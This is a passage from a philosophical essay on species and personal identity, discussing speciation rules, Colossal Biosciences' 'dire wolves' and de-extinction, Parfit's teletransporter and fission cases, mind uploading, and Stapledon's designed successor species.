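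The budding rule matches ordinary speech, but it depends on more than descent. Both kinds of bear descend from the same ancestral population, and we call one of them the parent because it is more numerous, more widespread and, we assume, more like the ancestor. If a lineage split into two equal halves that changed equally, we couldn't use the rule to decide which was the parent.

### A settlement off Earth

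Suppose 10,000 people settle a planet around another star and lose contact with Earth. Over several hundred thousand years, natural selection and chance change the settlers until they could no longer have children with people from Earth. Meanwhile, the population on Earth stays as it is today. In a variant, everyone leaves Earth, and all of humanity changes as much as the settlers did.

| Rule | Has *Homo sapiens* ended if some people leave and change? | Has it ended if everyone leaves and changes? |
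|---|---|---|
| No end without a split | Undecided, since there was a split | No |
| Hennig's convention | Yes, when the lineage split | No |
| Trait rule | No, it continues on Earth | Yes |
| Budding rule | No, it continues on Earth | Undecided, since nothing budded off |

Hennig's convention and the trait rule give opposite answers in both stories. Under Hennig's convention, *Homo sapiens* ends when only some people leave, although billions of people on Earth are unchanged. If everyone leaves, the species continues, although no one like us exists any more. In each story, supporters of the two rules still agree about every birth, death, gene and body.

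Hennig's convention also makes a being's species depend on distant events. Suppose a plague kills everyone on Earth. If it strikes before the two populations have become separate species, the lineage never divided, and the settlers remain *Homo sapiens* however much they change later. If it strikes afterwards, the settlers belong to a new species. Yet the settlers might be exactly alike in both cases and never hear of the plague.

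No one on Earth could tell when the split was complete. Burbrink, Crother and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical and philosophical problems with the subspecies rank*, regard species as historical individuals whose boundaries are fuzzy in space and time. They point out that almost 70 percent of the most closely related pairs of vertebrate species live apart, so biologists cannot observe whether they would interbreed. Some lineages stay distinct for very long periods despite exchanging genes, while others begin to separate and then merge again within a few generations. If ships resumed travel between the planets, populations that had looked like separate species might turn out to still be one.

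The example makes the end of *Homo sapiens* look less important than it sounds, at least when the species ends only because its lineage branches. Birds show how little descent guarantees, since almost any particular feature can disappear over enough generations. A creature as different from us as a sparrow is from *Tyrannosaurus* could fulfil a person's hope of having descendants in a hundred million years.

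### How Colossal made its wolves

Scientists at Colossal Biosciences sequenced DNA from two dire wolf fossils, a tooth about 13,000 years old and a skull about 72,000 years old, and compared it with the DNA of living relatives. They then edited cells grown from grey wolf blood. *Colossal Announces World's First De-Extinction* (2025) reports 20 edits in 14 genes, chosen to affect size, build and coat. Fifteen of the edits copy the sequences of dire wolf variants, but no ancient DNA went into the cells. The scientists put the nuclei of the edited cells into dog eggs and implanted the embryos in surrogate dogs, producing three pups, Romulus, Remus and Khaleesi.

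The other five edits produce the desired traits without using dire wolf variants. Dire wolves had distinctive versions of three pigment genes that would have given them pale coats, but changes to those genes can make grey wolves deaf or blind. The company therefore disabled two other genes to make the coats white. Colossal Biosciences' *Is Colossal’s Dire Wolf Really a Dire Wolf?* later treated all 20 variants as if they had come from the dire wolf genome, which does not match the company's earlier count.

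In *Two New Dire Wolf Puppies Boost Colossal Biosciences' Quest*, Kluger (2026) reports two more births, Baer in September 2026 and Ghost in October. The five animals are not yet a breeding population. According to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026), they come from the cells of two male grey wolves. Khaleesi looks female but has male chromosomes and cannot reproduce. Colossal intends to use cells from female wolves later and hopes for a self-sustaining population in captivity.

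The dire wolf's lineage split from the grey wolf's long ago. In *On the ancestry and evolution of the extinct dire wolf*, Gedman, Pirovich and colleagues (2025), most of them Colossal employees or collaborators, estimate that it separated from the lineages of living canids about 4.5 million years ago. They trace about two-thirds of the dire wolf's ancestry to a close relative of the line leading to grey wolves, coyotes and dholes, and the rest to a much older branch, so the dire wolf itself seems to have come from a mixing of lineages.

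Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to ‘De-extinct’ Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started* reports that the two genomes differ by about 12 million DNA letters. Colossal copied 15 variants, or roughly one for every 800,000 differences. This comparison is a little unfair to the company, since most of the differences probably have no effect on the animal. But Gedman and colleagues found 80 genes in which natural selection seems to have favoured change in dire wolves, and Colossal edited only 14 genes in all.

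### Is looking like a dire wolf enough?

Beth Shapiro, the company's chief scientist, defends the name on the basis of likeness. "We're using a morphological species concept," she says in Scientific American's *Did Scientists Actually De-Extinct the Dire Wolf?*, referring to a concept that classifies animals by their form. She adds that the aim was a functional version of the species, not a genetic duplicate. She has also openly called the animals "grey wolves with 20 edits", as quoted in Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*.

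Wild dog specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, the body that assesses which species are threatened, rejected the claim within two weeks. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) concludes that the animals are neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. It finds no evidence that the animals differ in form from grey wolves or resemble dire wolves, whose behaviour and ecology we only partly understand. The mammoths and giant sloths that lived alongside dire wolves are also gone, and grey wolves already fill the ecological role that remains.

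Colossal's wolves may fail even the test of likeness that the company chose. Kluger expects the new pups to reach more than 59 kilograms, close to the 60 to 68 that Gedman and colleagues give for dire wolves, but the largest grey wolves are also about that size. Tom Gilbert, a geneticist who advises Colossal and helped study the ancient genomes, thinks a real dire wolf would have looked like a slightly larger coyote. The company replies that the dire wolf's pigment genes suggest a pale coat.

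A closer resemblance would not solve the problem. Coyne (2026), in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux "dire wolves"*, objects that if looks were enough, a breeder could make a dire wolf by selecting dogs to be big and white. In *Philosophers On The Science & Ethics of Resurrecting Extinct Species* (Hiller, Odenbaugh and colleagues, 2025), the philosopher Jay Odenbaugh notes that some species of leopard frog look the same but have different calls and mating behaviour, so classifying them by looks would wrongly merge them. Shapiro could reply that likeness should include genes and behaviour. That standard would exclude the dogs and separate the frog species, but it would also exclude her wolves.

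### Could a perfect copy be the same species?

Future scientists might write an entire dire wolf genome into a cell. If a species is a kind, the resulting animals could be dire wolves, because a kind can have no members for a time and then have some again. Hull and Ghiselin held that a species is an individual, so an extinct one can never return. Hull reasoned that reproduction happens only through contact, so a species needs an unbroken history.

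Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, find this inconclusive. They reply that new members of a species normally come from living ones, but that the dispute is about whether they must. They also note that an individual thing may be able to stop existing and then exist again. If a watchmaker takes a watch apart and reassembles it, the owner gets the same watch back, even if no watch existed while it was in pieces.

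How well the watch comparison works depends on what remained during the gap. It suits the bucardo, a Spanish wild goat, quite well. Scientists froze cells from one of the last bucardos and later used them to produce a clone, which died within minutes of birth. Because the cells had survived in the freezer, the clone descended from that animal much as a child conceived with a dead man's frozen sperm descends from him. The dire wolf left only bone and broken DNA, from which scientists could read a sequence but not grow a cell.

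Still, reading and copying a sequence might count as an indirect kind of inheritance. Some philosophers describe de-extinction as delayed reproduction with human help, in which animals get their genes from long-dead ancestors. Parents also pass on copies of their DNA, and few of the original atoms last for many generations. If copying through a computer record counts as inheritance, animals with a complete dire wolf genome would have dire wolf ancestors. Colossal's wolves, which have fifteen dire wolf variants in an otherwise grey wolf genome, would then have a trace of dire wolf ancestry. The palaeoecologist Jacquelyn Gill told Scientific American that she has Neanderthal genes and no one would call her a Neanderthal.

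This makes the contrast between descent and likeness less sharp. A perfect copy made from a record has a causal link to the original, whereas an identical animal that evolved by chance on another planet has none. Someone who thinks history matters could therefore accept the copy and reject the chance double, though Hull would reject both. Slater and Clatterbuck recommend choosing a species concept to suit the purpose, and accept that this may allow de-extinction for some purposes but not others.

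### Humans recreated from records

Suppose every human being dies, and thousands of years later machines or visitors from elsewhere find an archive and use it to make people. If the archive contains frozen embryos, the new people are plainly children of the old ones, born very late. If it contains only digital genomes, the new people descend from the old ones by way of a record. If it contains only anatomy books and portraits, and the makers design a genome that produces similar bodies, the new people are connected to the old ones only by likeness and by the makers' use of the books.

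In the case of the digital genomes, the philosophers disagree about whether *Homo sapiens* has returned. If it has, the original disaster was not terminal extinction, which has to be permanent. If Hull is right that it has not, the extinction was terminal, and the new people are successors who are exactly like us. Slater and Clatterbuck's example of a cloned Hitler gives a reason to think these successors would at least be human, because the clone would not be Hitler but would presumably still be a human being.

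Even if the human species were brought back after the disaster, everyone who died in it would still be dead, since a species can return without any of its earlier members. Odenbaugh discusses the argument that people should make amends by restoring species they helped to destroy, and the usual objection that this works only if they restore the very species they harmed. Restoring the very same human species would still leave most of the wrong unrepaired, because the main victims of a disaster are the people it kills.

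Genomes would not restore a way of life either. Gill notes that some ice-age animal behavior was cultural, passed from one generation to the next. Far more of human behavior is. Infants made from an archive would have no language until someone taught them one, and their makers would have to choose among the thousands of languages, religions and customs on record. If the children learned to read Homer and came to love him, they would have a real inheritance from earlier people, whether their genes came from an embryo, a file or a designer.

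### Could the choice of rule matter morally?

A rule for naming species can't by itself make anyone better or worse off. As with the Neanderthals, a taxonomist could put the recreated people in a separate species without giving anyone a reason to treat them worse. Remaking a species can also have some value even if the result is a different species. In *Why wake the dead?*, Lean rejects three arguments that remade animals ought to belong to the extinct species, and describes de-extinction as a way of using what is left of lost populations.

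But the names have consequences. In the essays by Hiller and colleagues, Corinne Persinger and Clare Palmer describe efforts to protect the red wolf, whose only wild population lives in North Carolina. To stop red wolves from breeding with coyotes, the 2023 recovery plan gives priority to sterilising 10 percent of the local coyotes and killing 5 percent. An earlier plan recommended killing any hybrid pups, so whether a pup counted as a red wolf could determine whether it lived. Persinger and Palmer argue that conservationists should often care less about genetic purity and more about whether animals thrive and play a useful role in their ecosystem.

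Something similar could happen in the settlement example if a treaty signed before the ships left gave rights to all members of *Homo sapiens* and no one else. Under the trait rule or the budding rule, the settlers would eventually lose their rights. Under Hennig's convention, everyone on Earth would lose them too. The treaty would be at fault for basing rights on species rather than on what gives people a claim to them, such as the ability to suffer or to reason.

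## One person copied, divided or replaced piece by piece

Biologists can disagree about whether an ancestral species ends when its lineage splits, and their disagreement leaves no animal worse off. The question seems far more urgent when a person is split. A woman awaiting an operation that would divide her into two people wants to know whether she is about to die, and it would be strange to tell her that the answer depends on which convention she prefers.

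The British philosopher Derek Parfit used a series of imaginary cases to argue that personal identity involves less than people suppose, and that it is not what they should care about when they think about their own survival.

### Parfit's cases

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines travelling to Mars by teletransporter. A scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. A machine on Mars receives the record by radio and uses it to build an exactly similar body from new matter. The man who wakes there remembers pressing the button and has the same shaving cut on his lip. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, while others think Parfit died in the scanner and the man on Mars, his Replica, is someone new.

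In a second version, the Branch-Line Case, the scanner no longer destroys the original body but damages its heart, so the man on Earth has only a few days to live. He talks over an intercom to his Replica, who loves the same woman and has the same half-written book in mind. The Replica promises to look after the family and finish the book. They seem to be two people, since either can be in pain while the other feels nothing. But the machine on Mars did the same thing in both versions. If the Replica is someone else in this version, it is unclear how he could have been Parfit in the first.

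The third case, which Parfit takes from the philosopher David Wiggins, involves division rather than copying. Parfit imagines that he is one of identical triplets. An accident has ruined his body and his brothers' brains, so surgeons divide his brain and put half into each brother's body. Two men wake up, each with Parfit's character and apparent memories of his life. Philosophers call this fission because one thing has continued as two, each with an equally good claim to be the original.

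Parts of this story have happened. People have survived strokes and injuries that disabled one hemisphere of the brain. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres between the hemispheres, and Parfit took the results to show that one person can have two separate streams of consciousness. In his simplified version of the tests, a patient looks at a screen that is half red and half blue, and one hand writes "red" while the other writes "blue". Parfit's interpretation is less secure than he thought. In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two such patients, who could respond with either hand to objects anywhere in their field of vision, and concluded that the operation had divided their perception but not their consciousness. Parfit also concedes that surgeons may never be able to divide the lower brain without harming it, but he regards this as a merely technical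 obstacle.

In the fourth case, Parfit imagines a range of possible operations, which he calls the Combined Spectrum. Scientists replace some of his cells with cells modelled on those of the actress Greta Garbo when she was thirty. If they replace only a few, he wakes up with a new liking for acting and one or two of her memories. If they replace more, he loses more of his own past and looks more like her. At the far end, they destroy his body and build a replica of Garbo.

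The person who wakes up is clearly Parfit at the near end of the range and clearly not Parfit at the far end. If every case in between has a definite answer, then at some point a few cells and one small change of character make the difference between life and death, and no experiment could show where. Asking the patients would not help, because the operation changes their beliefs about who they are. Parfit finds it impossible to believe in such a hidden line. He concludes that in the middle of the range the question "Will it be me?" has no answer, and that someone who knew every fact about the cells, memories and traits would not be missing anything. Similarly, the French Socialist Party split in two in 1881, and once we know what its members did, there is no further fact to discover about whether the old party survived.

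The philosopher Anthony Brueckner objected that this reply only multiplies the problem, because a range with a clear beginning, an unclear middle and a clear end seems to contain two hidden lines instead of one. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) admits that he does not know how to deal with borderline cases of borderline cases. He still thinks there must be some borderline cases, unless people have something like an indivisible soul.

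### The division argument

Parfit gave the argument from division several times, beginning with *Personal Identity* (1971). With its supporting steps written out, it runs as follows.

1. A person would survive if surgeons moved her whole brain into a new body and her psychology came with it.
2. A person can survive with only half of her brain working.
3. So she would survive if surgeons transplanted one half of her brain and destroyed the other.
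4. When surgeons transplant both halves, her relation to each resulting person is, in itself, just what her relation to the only resulting person would have been in step 3.
5. Whether that relation contains what matters in survival does not depend on what happens to the other half of her brain.
6. So her relation to each of the two people contains what matters.
7. It is not true that she is identical to each of them.
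8. So what matters in survival is not identity.

Step 7 depends on the logic of numerical identity. The two resulting people can live on different continents and might one day play tennis without recognising each other, so they are two people, and one person cannot be identical to both. There is also no reason to pick one of them as the original, because the halves are exactly alike. Parfit challenges the suggestion that the two together make up the original person by imagining a duel in which one shoots the other. It would be hard to say whether this was murder, suicide or both.

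David Lewis tried to avoid the conclusion by arguing that two people were present all along, sharing a body and a mental life until the operation separated them. Identity and what matters then still coincide, since each of the two goes on living. The drawback is that the number of people in a waiting room today depends on what a surgeon does tomorrow. Parfit calls the proposal ingenious but thinks it stretches the concept of a person too far.

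Mark Johnston objects that if the question of who survives has no answer, it is not definitely true that the original person is neither of the two resulting people. He thinks this would have to be definitely true to show that identity does not matter. Parfit replies that this gives an odd importance to definite non-existence. If it mattered greatly that a patient would definitely be dead, it should also matter that she would not definitely be alive. In *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, Gustafsson (2018) argues that Parfit's reasoning fails against the view that what matters is being identical with somebody or other who is alive later, but that a modified argument works.

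Parfit is willing to say that the original person is neither of the resulting people, because this is the least arbitrary description. But he thinks it would be irrational to fear division as much as death. In the chapter *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, he compares someone with that fear to a person who refuses a drug that would double her remaining years because she thinks that doubling them would kill her. Division has drawbacks, since both people would want to write the same book and live with the same partner. It also has advantages, since one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, and each could be proud of the other.

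Someone can accept every step of the argument and still refuse to enter the teletransporter, because half of the original brain goes on living in each of the two people, while no part of it survives teletransportation. Parfit argued separately that what matters is psychological continuity and the direct links of memory and intention that make it up, whatever causes them. In *What Matters in Survival* (2021), Ehring goes further and argues that no relation to a future person gives anyone a basic reason for special concern about that person.

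### Williams and the fear of pain

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, tells what is arguably the same story twice. In the first telling, two men, A and B, enter a machine, and afterwards each body has the memories and character the other had before. One of the resulting people will receive a large sum of money, and the other will be tortured. If A chooses selfishly beforehand, it seems sensible for him to send the money to B's body, because he expects to wake up there. This suggests that a person goes wherever their memories and character go.

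In the second telling, a man learns that someone will torture him tomorrow. His captor adds that before the torture he will lose all his memories, then acquire a different character and someone else's memories. None of this seems to give him a reason to stop being afraid, and losing his mind looks like one more thing to dread. Yet the same things happen to A's body in the first story. The second story leaves out only the other man, and it is hard to see how he could learn from facts about another man's brain whether the pain will be his own.

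Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, focuses on this difference in point of view. People tend to favor psychological continuity when they picture the exchange from outside, and bodily continuity when they imagine undergoing it.

Parfit answers by showing that this kind of reasoning would also prove something false. He divides the second story into many small steps, each of which removes a few memories and adds a few of Napoleon's. No single step seems to end the patient's life, which suggests that the patient survives them all and that survival does not depend on the patient's psychology. But surgeons might also replace 1 percent of a patient's cells with exact duplicates, or 50 percent, or all of them. No single step seems fatal in this series either, which suggests that survival does not depend on the original body. The Garbo case combines both kinds of change, and there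 the patient plainly does not survive to the end. So a person may not survive the whole series even if no small step seems fatal.

That reply weakens Williams's argument for bodily continuity, but it does not remove the fear of future pain. A patient in the middle of the range who knows that someone will wake up in agony will find it hard to believe that "Will it be me?" is an empty question. Someone drifting in and out of consciousness can be half in pain, but it is hard to imagine that a person fully in pain is only partly oneself. Parfit treats this difficulty as a sign of how firmly people believe in a deeper fact about identity that does not exist, while Williams would treat it as evidence about what people are.

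### Animals and closest continuers

Eric Olson's animalism conflicts with the first step of the division argument. In *The Human Animal* (1997), he holds that when surgeons move a cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, they move an organ, as they would in a liver transplant. The patient is the living animal left behind without a cerebrum. His main argument that people are animals starts with the human animal in the reader's chair. It has a working brain, so presumably it can think. If the reader were something else, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and neither could tell which one it was.

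Parfit expected some people to reject the transplant case. In a footnote to *Personal Identity*, he says that they are not making a mistake, and that his argument would need a different example to convince them. Olson allows that it might be reasonable for someone to care about whoever receives her cerebrum as she now cares about her own future, even though that person would be somebody else. An animalist who accepts this agrees with Parfit that what matters can be preserved without identity, and does not need a case of division to reach that conclusion.

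Robert Nozick's closest-continuer account, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), keeps identity but makes it depend on which other candidates exist. A later person is the same as an earlier one if she grew out of the earlier one in the right way, is close enough to her, and is closer than anyone else. In the Branch-Line Case, the man on Earth is the closest continuer because he has Parfit's body as well as his psychology. If the scanner had destroyed that body, no one would have been closer than the Replica, who might have been close enough to be Parfit. The account also fits the way people talk about the Ship of Theseus, since the rebuilt ship seems a much better candidate for being the original if the repaired one has sunk.

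Nozick's account has trouble with ties. If the two halves of a person's brain are transplanted into two equally similar brothers, neither brother is closer to the original person, who has therefore ceased to exist. But if one half is transplanted successfully and a nurse drops and destroys the other, the patient survives, and only because of the accident. Parfit gives a similar example in which his Replica has been living on Mars for some time when scientists near Jupiter build another from the same record. If the two Replicas are equally close to the original, Parfit ceases to exist at that moment, although nobody on Mars, including the Replica there, notices any change.

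Williams held that whether a future person is me should depend only on the relation between the two of us, and that something as important as my survival should not depend on a trivial fact. Nozick has to reject the first requirement. He can make the result easier to accept by adding that a tie is much less bad than death. But if having two continuers is nearly as good as having one, and only identity is missing, then identity is not what makes survival worth having, which is Parfit's conclusion.

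### Moving a mind to a machine

Uploading would mean reproducing the workings of someone's brain in an artificial system, so that her memories and character continued there. Writers usually compare two methods. In gradual replacement, microscopic devices replace the neurons one by one. In scan-and-copy, technicians preserve the brain, slice it, scan the slices and build an artificial brain from the scans. Scan-and-copy is a form of teletransportation in which the copy has a different kind of body.

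The table gives the verdicts that seem to follow from each view, supposing that both methods work and that the result is conscious.

| What a person's survival requires | Gradual replacement | Scan-and-copy, one copy | Scan-and-copy, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity that does not branch, from any reliable cause | Survives | Survives | Is neither copy |
| Physical continuity of the brain | Survives, if an artificial brain can be the same brain | Dies | Dies |
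| The life of the organism (animalism) | Unclear while the rest of the body lives | Dies | Dies |
| Being the closest continuer | Survives, if close enough | Survives, if close enough | Is neither copy |

Animalists have the most trouble with the gradual method. A man with an artificial heart is still a living animal, and perhaps a man with an artificial brain would be too, as long as it kept his body breathing. But if someone then removed the artificial brain and connected it to a computer network, the animal would stay behind.

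Many people who would accept the gradual method would refuse scan-and-copy because they think it makes "just a copy". Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this preference is a mistake. They suppose that both methods produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and compare each with a third method in which devices spread through the brain, learn what every neuron does and then replace all the neurons at once.

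Instantaneous replacement seems to differ from scan-and-copy mainly in distance, since the new brain is inside the old skull instead of across the room. But even then, each device has to sit about 10 to 100 microns from the neuron it replaces. Across some 86 billion neurons, these displacements add up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. Wiley and Koene ask why a person should survive many short moves but die from a longer one. If there is a fatal distance, nobody can say what it is. If survival instead fades with distance, two brains that are exactly alike but built at different distances would contain different proportions of the original person.

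Wiley and Koene then make the same argument about speed. Even the slow method is fairly fast, because finishing in a hundred days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in one day would mean replacing a million. If slow replacement preserved the person and instant replacement did not, survival would have to stop or fade away somewhere between those speeds, and again no point looks special. They conclude that either both methods preserve the person or neither does, without claiming that either is safe. A reader who is certain that scan-and-copy kills could therefore accept their argument and refuse slow replacement too.

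A comparison with paintings shows where the argument is weak. Suppose that restorers replace a damaged portrait fleck by fleck over a century, until no original paint is left. Another museum burns an identical portrait and prints a perfect copy the next day. The two results might be exactly alike, and replacement could happen at any speed in between, with no obvious cut-off. Yet it is reasonable to say that the first museum still has its painting and the second does not. Numerical identity often depends on how a thing came about as well as on what it is like, so an exact match does not show that the original has survived.

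The missing cut-off doesn't settle the matter either. Wiley and Koene reply that their case is unlike the puzzle about when a heap of sand stops being a heap, because everyone agrees that a heap differs from a few grains, whereas people dispute whether slow and instant replacement differ. That is fair, but it shows only that nobody may assume a difference at the start, not that there is none. Speed could also matter for an ordinary physical reason. In slow replacement, each new device works for a time alongside old neurons, as new planks do alongside old ones in a ship that stays afloat. In instant replacement, no new part ever works with an old one. Parfit himself notes that piecemeal repair can preserve physical continuity, whereas destroying a body and building a replica cannot.

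So it is not a fallacy to think that the same person survives one method but not the other. But Wiley and Koene's argument is stronger against the idea that this difference matters. A customer who pays extra for the slow method gets a machine with the same memories, plans and affections that the fast one would have given her. If she thinks the extra money buys something valuable, she needs to say why it matters to her that old and new neurons once worked side by side. She may have practical reasons, such as a slow procedure being easier to stop if something goes wrong, but Wiley and Koene set these aside by supposing that both methods work perfectly.

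Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, turns Parfit's reasoning against those who hope to escape ageing and death by uploading. Weir argues that their hope makes sense if personal identity is a deep fact, because then it matters enormously that the person enjoying the long machine life is oneself. But they usually think uploading works because they believe a person is just a pattern, and on that view, if Parfit is right, it doesn't matter whether the upload is oneself. The dilemma slightly overstates the case against uploading. As Weir acknowledges, Parfit allowed some concern for later people who carry on one's memories and plans, and someone could want an upload to finish a book or look after a daughter. It is harder to see how she could want it as an escape from death as she used to fear it.

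### Which changes seem to end a person

Philosophers in this debate rely heavily on what "most of us" would say, and psychologists have asked people. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014), in *The Essential Moral Self*, ran five experiments on which mental changes people regard as changes of identity. In one, participants read about a man who lost something through brain surgery, such as the ability to recognise objects, the memories of his own life or his moral conscience. He seemed most like a different person when he lost his conscience. Memory also mattered, but across the experiments moral traits mattered most, whereas Locke and most of his successors had put memory first.

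A year later, in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols reported a survey of 248 people who had a relative with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys the ability to move. Frontotemporal dementia often changes how people treat others, and relatives of these patients reported the greatest change in who the patient was. Relatives of patients with ALS reported the least. When Strohminger and Nichols separated the effects of the symptoms statistically, damage to moral traits predicted the change relatives reported, and memory loss had no measurable effect of its own.

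In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Kevin Tobia (2015) studied whether people judge identity differently when someone changes for the better or for the worse. Gage was an American railway foreman whose character reportedly became much worse after an iron rod passed through his skull in 1848. Some participants read about a kind man who became cruel after such an accident, and others about a cruel man who became kind. The change was equally large in both stories, but participants were more inclined to say that the original man was gone if he had become cruel. One explanation is that people think everyone has a good "true self", so they see improvement as that self emerging and decline as its loss. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2017) found the same asymmetry for things that are not persons in *Normative Judgments and Individual Essence*.

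Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, object that experiments of this kind confuse similarity with numerical identity. If they are right, the experiments don't show that morality, rather than memory, makes someone the same person. A daughter who says that her father "isn't the same person any more" may mean only that he has changed terribly. She still visits him and still thinks he owns his house. Tobia's result strengthens the objection, because whether someone is numerically the same person should not depend on whether he got better or worse. Participants' answers probably reflect something else, such as whether they can still see in him the man they would have wanted to know.

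Surveys also mostly ask about other people. Williams's two stories show that people's answers can change when they imagine themselves as the patient. A man who learns that he will lose his conscience tomorrow and then be tortured will probably still fear the pain as his own.

The experiments are better evidence of what people value in one another. Parfit claimed that what matters in survival is a set of psychological links, and he left open how much each one counts. If families can bear the loss of memories more easily than the loss of kindness, that is some evidence that kindness counts for more, at least to those who love the patient. The experiments also give a reason to be careful when judging whether humanity has survived. If people are readier to say that something has survived when it has improved, then someone who says that humanity "lives on" in a wiser civilisation, or "died" in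 a brutal one, may be praising or condemning the outcome without having noticed any separate fact about survival.

### From persons to species

Parfit began with the reverse comparison, from nations to persons. In *Personal Identity*, he observes that nobody thinks there must be an answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066, and asks why people insist on an answer in their own case. The belief that personal identity involves a deep further fact is hard to give up. Hardly anyone believes this about species, which have nothing that could be taken for an indivisible soul, so Parfit's view of identity should be easier to accept for species than for persons.

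The division argument also applies to species, where it relies less on imagined cases. Under Hennig's convention, a species ends when its lineage splits, but each branch may carry on everything people valued in the old population. If so, mourning the ancestral species because of the split would be the same mistake that Parfit finds in the fear of division.

Parfit also describes imaginary beings who are even more like a lineage. They resemble us, except that they reproduce by dividing. Each one remembers most of its immediate predecessor's life and carries out its intentions, so each division is as good as survival. After enough divisions, the memories have faded and other ambitions have replaced the old ones. An unbroken chain of psychological continuity still joins the first being to the last, but there may be no direct link between them. Parfit suggests that the first has as much in common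 with a remote descendant as a person has with his great-great-grandson. He thinks that the direct links, which he calls connectedness, matter more than the unbroken chain. If something similar is true of humanity, an unbroken line of descent into the far future is worth little unless some of what people care about also survives.

*Species identity*, a post on the website of the Canadian Philosophical Association, draws this conclusion explicitly. It assumes that people should care whether later people share their outlook and pursue what they value, not whether those people are literally themselves, and it applies the same idea to our descendants. Suppose that our distant descendants torture children as an art form and despise us as primitives, while a rival species with no human ancestors supports what we care about most. According to the post, we should help the rivals if we can. In a second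 example, later beings no longer share all our values, but their values developed out of ours and they have thought about them much more deeply than we have about ours. The post recommends leaving them a suitable planet and trusting their judgement.

The post's starting assumption is hard to accept for persons. According to the post, someone who expects to lose her point of view and all her aims should be ready to work against the interests of the person she will become. But Williams's prisoner would lose both and still have reason to fear the pain. Nobody anticipates being *Homo sapiens* in a million years or dreads feeling its pain, so this kind of fear is no objection to the claim that survival of the species is not what matters.

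But the same difference removes what gave Parfit's positive claim its content. He could ask what matters in survival because people already have a special concern for their own futures, and he could then look for the relation that justifies it. A species has no such concern. Only its members do, and they care about different things, such as their grandchildren, their language, their religion, or the success of science. Memory, intention and character are obvious things to look for in the case of persons, but there is no agreed list for humanity, and no shared concern from which to derive one. Parfit's negative conclusion therefore carries over better than his positive one. We have good reason to doubt that the survival of the species is what matters in itself, but much less idea of what matters instead.

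A species also differs from a person in how its parts relate to the whole. It continues through the births and deaths of separate individuals, each with a life to lose, whereas a person at thirty does not have to die for the same person to exist at forty. The interests of these individuals can conflict with those of the species. Finneron-Burns gives the example of people who must accept lower well-being, perhaps even suffering, to reduce a risk of extinction from climate change. A patient can accept a painful operation because she will benefit later, but no one can justify this sacrifice by saying that humanity will benefit later, because some people would make the sacrifice and others would receive the benefit. The cruel descendants in *Species identity* also have interests of their own. Their cruelty may be a reason to stop them, but their lack of kinship with us does not make their pain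 unimportant.

For the same reason, the Branch-Line Case is a better model of humanity's replacement than simple teletransportation. Successors would probably appear while many human beings were still alive, and those people would be in the position of the man on Earth whose Replica promises to finish his work. Parfit thought the man should find this prospect about as good as ordinary survival, because the Replica had his memories, his intentions and his love for his wife. Successors might carry on a civilisation's science without having any such link to a particular person. Even a perfect Replica would not give anyone the right to kill the man on Earth.

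## Humans who redesign themselves over many generations

Successors could also replace humanity without killing or copying anyone. Suppose parents in each generation make small changes to their children before birth, so that they are healthier, cleverer or kinder, and the children later do the same for their own. Everyone lives a full life, and every child grows up with parents much like herself. After enough generations, the descendants would fail every anatomical, genetic or behavioural test that people now use to recognise a human being. If the lineage never branched, biologists who think a species lasts until its lineage splits would still have to call them *Homo sapiens*, but that would not reassure an ancestor who hated what they had become.

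### Stapledon's Great Brains

*Last and First Men* (1930), by the British writer Olaf Stapledon, is a fictional history of eighteen human species over two billion years. We are the First Men, and the last species lives on Neptune. Some of the species evolve naturally, while others are designed by their predecessors.

The Third Men are short-lived people with twelve fingers and a passion for breeding animals. When they apply their skills to themselves, they begin with improvements nobody opposes, such as curing inherited diseases, making childbirth painless and postponing old age. Later they disagree about what to aim for. The orthodox party wants to perfect human beings without changing what they essentially are. Another party wants to breed mediums who can receive advice from the next world. A third believes intelligence sets humans apart, so it wants to breed for brain and leave as much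 of the rest as possible to machines.

After thousands of years, this last party produces the first of the Fourth Men, a brain that fills a concrete turret forty feet across. He has hands and enormous curiosity, but he cannot feel love, anger or fear. He designs thousands more Great Brains, and they come to rule the people who made them. When those people rebel, the Great Brains kill all of them except a docile strain and a few captives kept for experiments.

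Even with the planet to themselves, the Great Brains make no progress on the deepest questions. By studying their captives, they realise that these people value love, art and bodily activity as clearly as the Great Brains value knowledge. They conclude that their real weakness is a limited insight into values, which comes from having so little body. They cannot rebuild themselves, so they design the Fifth Men, who live for three thousand years, have all the feelings the Great Brains lack, and eventually destroy their designers.

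Stapledon's species change in bigger jumps than the family line in the first example, but parents who took small steps could have the same quarrel as the Third Men. Everyone can agree that children should have fewer diseases, but once the diseases are gone, people need another basis for deciding what to do next.

### Growing up into a posthuman

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that very large changes could be good for the people who undergo them. He calls a being posthuman if it goes far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology in at least one of three general capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling. He claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and he sets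 aside the risks, the costs and the effects on society.

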